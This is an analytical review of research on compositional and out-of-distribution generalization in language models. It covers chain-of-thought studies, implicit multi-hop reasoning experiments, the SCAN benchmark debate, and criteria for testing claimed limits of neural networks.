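test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

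Here B is the largest error possible on a single example, and Δ measures how much the test data differs from the training data, from 0 to 1. If none of the test combinations appeared in training, Δ is 1, and the theorem's upper limit on the error is 2B plus another term. The error can never exceed B, so this limit holds for every model, including one that solves every puzzle. A further theorem is that success becomes exponentially less likely as a problem becomes more unfamiliar. But its proof assumes that every new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

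Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, report nearly the opposite result on a similar task. Their models trained on short or restricted chains of symbol operations and then solved longer, unseen ones. This depended on writing out the current state at each step, so that the model had everything it needed for the next one. Models trained without written steps failed. Liang and colleagues also prove that

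error on the whole task ≤ C × k × (sum of the errors on the individual steps)

where k is the number of tokens in each step, and C doesn't depend on how many steps there are. A model that makes almost no errors on the individual steps will therefore also solve new combinations of them, provided that the errors were measured in the situations that arise in the new task. In the HUSP example, the model shifted the letters correctly but failed at a different step, copying the name of the remaining operation. Its training data had never required it to copy anything except "rotate", so the two studies don't contradict each other.

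Transformers struggled with compositional data in an earlier study, but *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that they generalized when their training included written steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* cites one study in which more data and larger models led to success on unseen combinations, as long as the training data had sufficient coverage, and another in which coverage alone was sometimes not enough.

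### Goedecke's objections

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke makes three main objections. The first is that the puzzles involve computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning involves choosing between approaches, noticing when one isn't working and trying another. A letter puzzle has a fixed procedure, so there are no other approaches to try.

He is right that the experiment can't test whether models recover from a wrong turn. But it is still relevant to the narrower question of whether a model can apply familiar operations in a new order. Most reasoning includes some routine steps, and a model that could never do this would have a serious weakness.

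Goedecke also argues that the model is far too small because the ability to reason appears only in larger models. He puts its size at about 600,000 parameters, almost nine times the figure the paper lists for the four-layer design. The results for models with up to 14 billion parameters largely resolve this objection, at least for models trained on the same narrow data.

Finally, he complains that the paper neither defines real reasoning nor compares models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. This is a good objection to the word "mirage", but it doesn't affect the scores. Most people would probably solve the letter puzzles easily, but they would already know the alphabet and understand that each instruction matters. A fair comparison would teach people the same few combinations using meaningless symbols.

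Two of the paper's conclusions still hold. Even large models trained on very uniform puzzles can fail completely when the puzzles change a little. A model's written steps can also be right when its answer is wrong, and vice versa, so users shouldn't treat the steps as proof of how it reached the answer.

The general claim about chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't follow. Commercial models train on far more varied material, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much a test question differs from that material. Without that measurement, a defender of the claim could say that every success is close to the training data. The defender could say this even of AI's 2026 proofs of long-open mathematical conjectures, because a new proof consists of familiar steps. The claim would then be compatible with any result, so it couldn't predict which problems a model will fail.

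### A better-supported limit

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, make a narrower claim, about combining several facts without writing out intermediate steps. They trained a model with the GPT-2 Small design from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which needs two hops. They then tested the model on different questions, which it had to answer immediately.

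The researchers increased the number of training questions until the model got more than 80% of the test questions right:

| Hops | Questions needed, 250 people and 10 relations | Questions needed, 500 people and 20 relations | Share of all possible questions in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With too little training data, the results gave almost no sign that the task was learnable. In the larger set, training on a million four-hop questions gave 6.3% accuracy, and training on two million gave 100%. A researcher who stopped at a million might well have reported that such models can't combine four facts.

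Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three points are weak evidence for an exponential curve. They also tried only a handful of dataset sizes, and the smallest was already enough for two hops. They then tested the cause and found that the need for data depended on the number of possible combinations, not the length of the chain. With 20 relations, a chain of k hops can take 20ᵏ forms. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, four-hop questions had 400 forms, as many as two-hop questions, and the model needed no more training questions than it did for two hops.

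They also examined where in the network each hop happened. They replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from a question that led to a different person after a particular hop, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right answer. Changing the person reached after the first hop had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second person had the largest effect in the next two layers, and changing later ones had the largest effect deeper in the network. Shallower versions of the model needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops.

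A theorem explains why depth should matter. All the relations in a question come before the person's name, and the model reads from left to right, so it processes the relations without knowing whom they concern. Only the last four tokens can bring the two together. In each layer, each attention head can pass at most p × d bits to each of these tokens, where d is the number of hidden dimensions and p is the number of bits per value. With H heads and L layers, that makes at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, telling apart all the possible chains of k relations takes more than k/2 bits. Therefore

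4LpdH ≥ k/2, so L ≥ k / (8pdH)

For a network of fixed width, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops. The proof assumes that the person's name doesn't affect which words the attention heads look at. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable, but they don't know whether the theorem holds without it.

The bound is also very loose. GPT-2 Small has 768 hidden dimensions and 12 heads in each layer, so with 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, and the theorem would require a second layer only for questions with more hops than that. It gives a reason to expect linear growth eventually, but it can't explain why these models needed three, four and five layers, and the evidence that they did comes from the experiments.

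The data requirement also depends on the training recipe. When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Counting the 132,000 easier questions it also trained on, the total fell by a factor of about nine. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start barely helped. With the staged order, each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed at that length by 2 to 2.5 instead of 10. The requirement still grew with each hop, but the tenfold increase is not a general property of transformers.

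The results hold for answers given in a single pass, without written steps. Writing down each intermediate person removes the need for extra layers, since the model can then use the whole network for every hop. Yao and colleagues tested template sentences, questions of at most four hops, and models of up to 770 million parameters. Within that range, larger models needed as many training questions as the small one, and GPT-2 Small with ordinary pretraining needed at least as many.

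### SCAN and a limit that didn't last

An older debate gives some idea of how well such claims hold up over time. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. They trained 180 versions of a recurrent network, at the time the leading architecture for translation, to turn commands into actions, with five runs of each version.

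With a random 80% of the commands for training, the best version got 99.8% of the rest right. Even 4% of the commands were enough for about 93%. Two other tests went much worse:

- The networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and then had to carry out longer ones. The best version scored 20.8%. Stopping too early was part of the problem, since the same version scored 60.2% when the researchers told it how many actions to produce.
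- The networks learned "jump" only by itself, while other verbs also appeared in longer commands such as "run twice". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best version scored 1.2%.

When "turn left" replaced "jump", the best score was 90.3%. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the networks had seen that action in many contexts.

Lake and Baroni concluded that current models were missing "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data". In one of their own experiments, this looks more like a difference in learning efficiency. Networks trained on 8 different longer commands with "jump" got 38.3% of the others right, compared with 77.8% after training on 16 and 88.4% after 32. The researchers wanted a learner that needs no such examples and believed people wouldn't need them either, but they didn't test any people.

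*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tried commands such as "jump around right", which combine familiar words in a new way. The networks now generalized considerably, but still not systematically. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made errors that followed no clear rule.

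Two papers from 2020 describe systems that solved the tests. The system in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* inferred explicit rules from 100 examples and scored 100% on both the length test and the "jump" test. The system in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, a network that controls a small symbolic machine, scored 100% in all five runs. Without the component that sorts words into categories, it scored 100% in two runs but only about 20% in the other three.

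Both systems contained symbolic parts, so they arguably support Lake and Baroni, who had suggested adding such structure to networks. Later successes are harder to reconcile with their claim. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) reports excellent results on tests of this kind from meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and learns to generalize from one to the next. These results required no change to the network's architecture. Lake and Baroni had also proposed this approach, and they later published some of the successful work.

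*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompt that enabled a language model to solve SCAN without further training. The model splits each command into easier parts and solves them in order. With a handful of examples, it scored 99.7% on every version of the test, including the one with longer commands. However, the examples supplied the method, and SCAN had been public for years, so parts of it may have been in the model's pretraining data.

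The 2017 results are still correct. Recurrent networks trained in that way fail those tests, and with 180 versions tested, poor settings are unlikely to be the reason. But all 180 had the same basic architecture, were trained on the same commands and had no other experience of language. The broader conclusion, that neural networks at the time could not generalize systematically, depended on conditions that later researchers changed.

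Solving SCAN didn't settle the general question either. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) placed similar commands in a simulated world, where their meaning depends on the objects present. Both methods it evaluated failed most of the tests, and the researchers concluded that much of the progress on SCAN had come from exploiting peculiarities of the dataset. A method may succeed on one artificial test by learning only what that test requires, and a network may fail only because the test left out something it needed.

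### Tests for a claimed limit

A model's failure is good evidence of a real limit only if the test was fair. Millière describes an experiment in which GPT-2 XL had to choose the right verb in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...". The model did worse than chance, and the researchers concluded that transformers were fundamentally limited in handling such nesting. But they had given their human subjects instructions, examples and feedback, and had given the model none. When another researcher put a few example sentences in the prompt, Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2 XL, did better than the people, even on the hardest sentences. Size alone probably doesn't explain its success, because the very large GPT-3 had failed without examples.

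A trend across scale is more informative than a failure at one size. Researchers should vary model size, data and training time separately, since changing only one can leave the real obstacle in place. Zhao and colleagues, for example, varied model size but kept the shortcut in the data. Training time matters too, as it did in Chan and colleagues' country comparisons. Millière cites a study in which transformers kept improving on new sentence structures long after their accuracy on familiar ones had stopped rising.

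Changing only the supposed cause should also restore the ability. Yao and colleagues did this by reducing the number of relation combinations. A successful change also proves that the test could have detected the ability. If no change works, the cause is still unknown and might be a fault in the experiment. If a very small change works, as with the "jump" commands, the original failure was a limit of the training data.

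Repeating an experiment with natural data helps guard against peculiarities of an artificial task. Lake and Baroni tried this on a small scale with English–French translation. They added the sentence "I am daxy" and its translation to the training data 1,000 times, then tested the invented adjective in eight other constructions. The network translated only one correctly, but it got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions. For facts combined without written steps, the Wikidata results of Detkov and colleagues are consistent with Yao's experiment, since accuracy from memory was much lower for longer chains. But those results don't show how much training data would have closed the gap.

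Only a theorem can show a limit that holds for datasets nobody has tried. Its assumptions have to hold for models people actually use, and it has to rule out success at a realistic size. Putting a real model's numbers into the formula is a useful check, as with GPT-2 Small and its 1.2 million hops.
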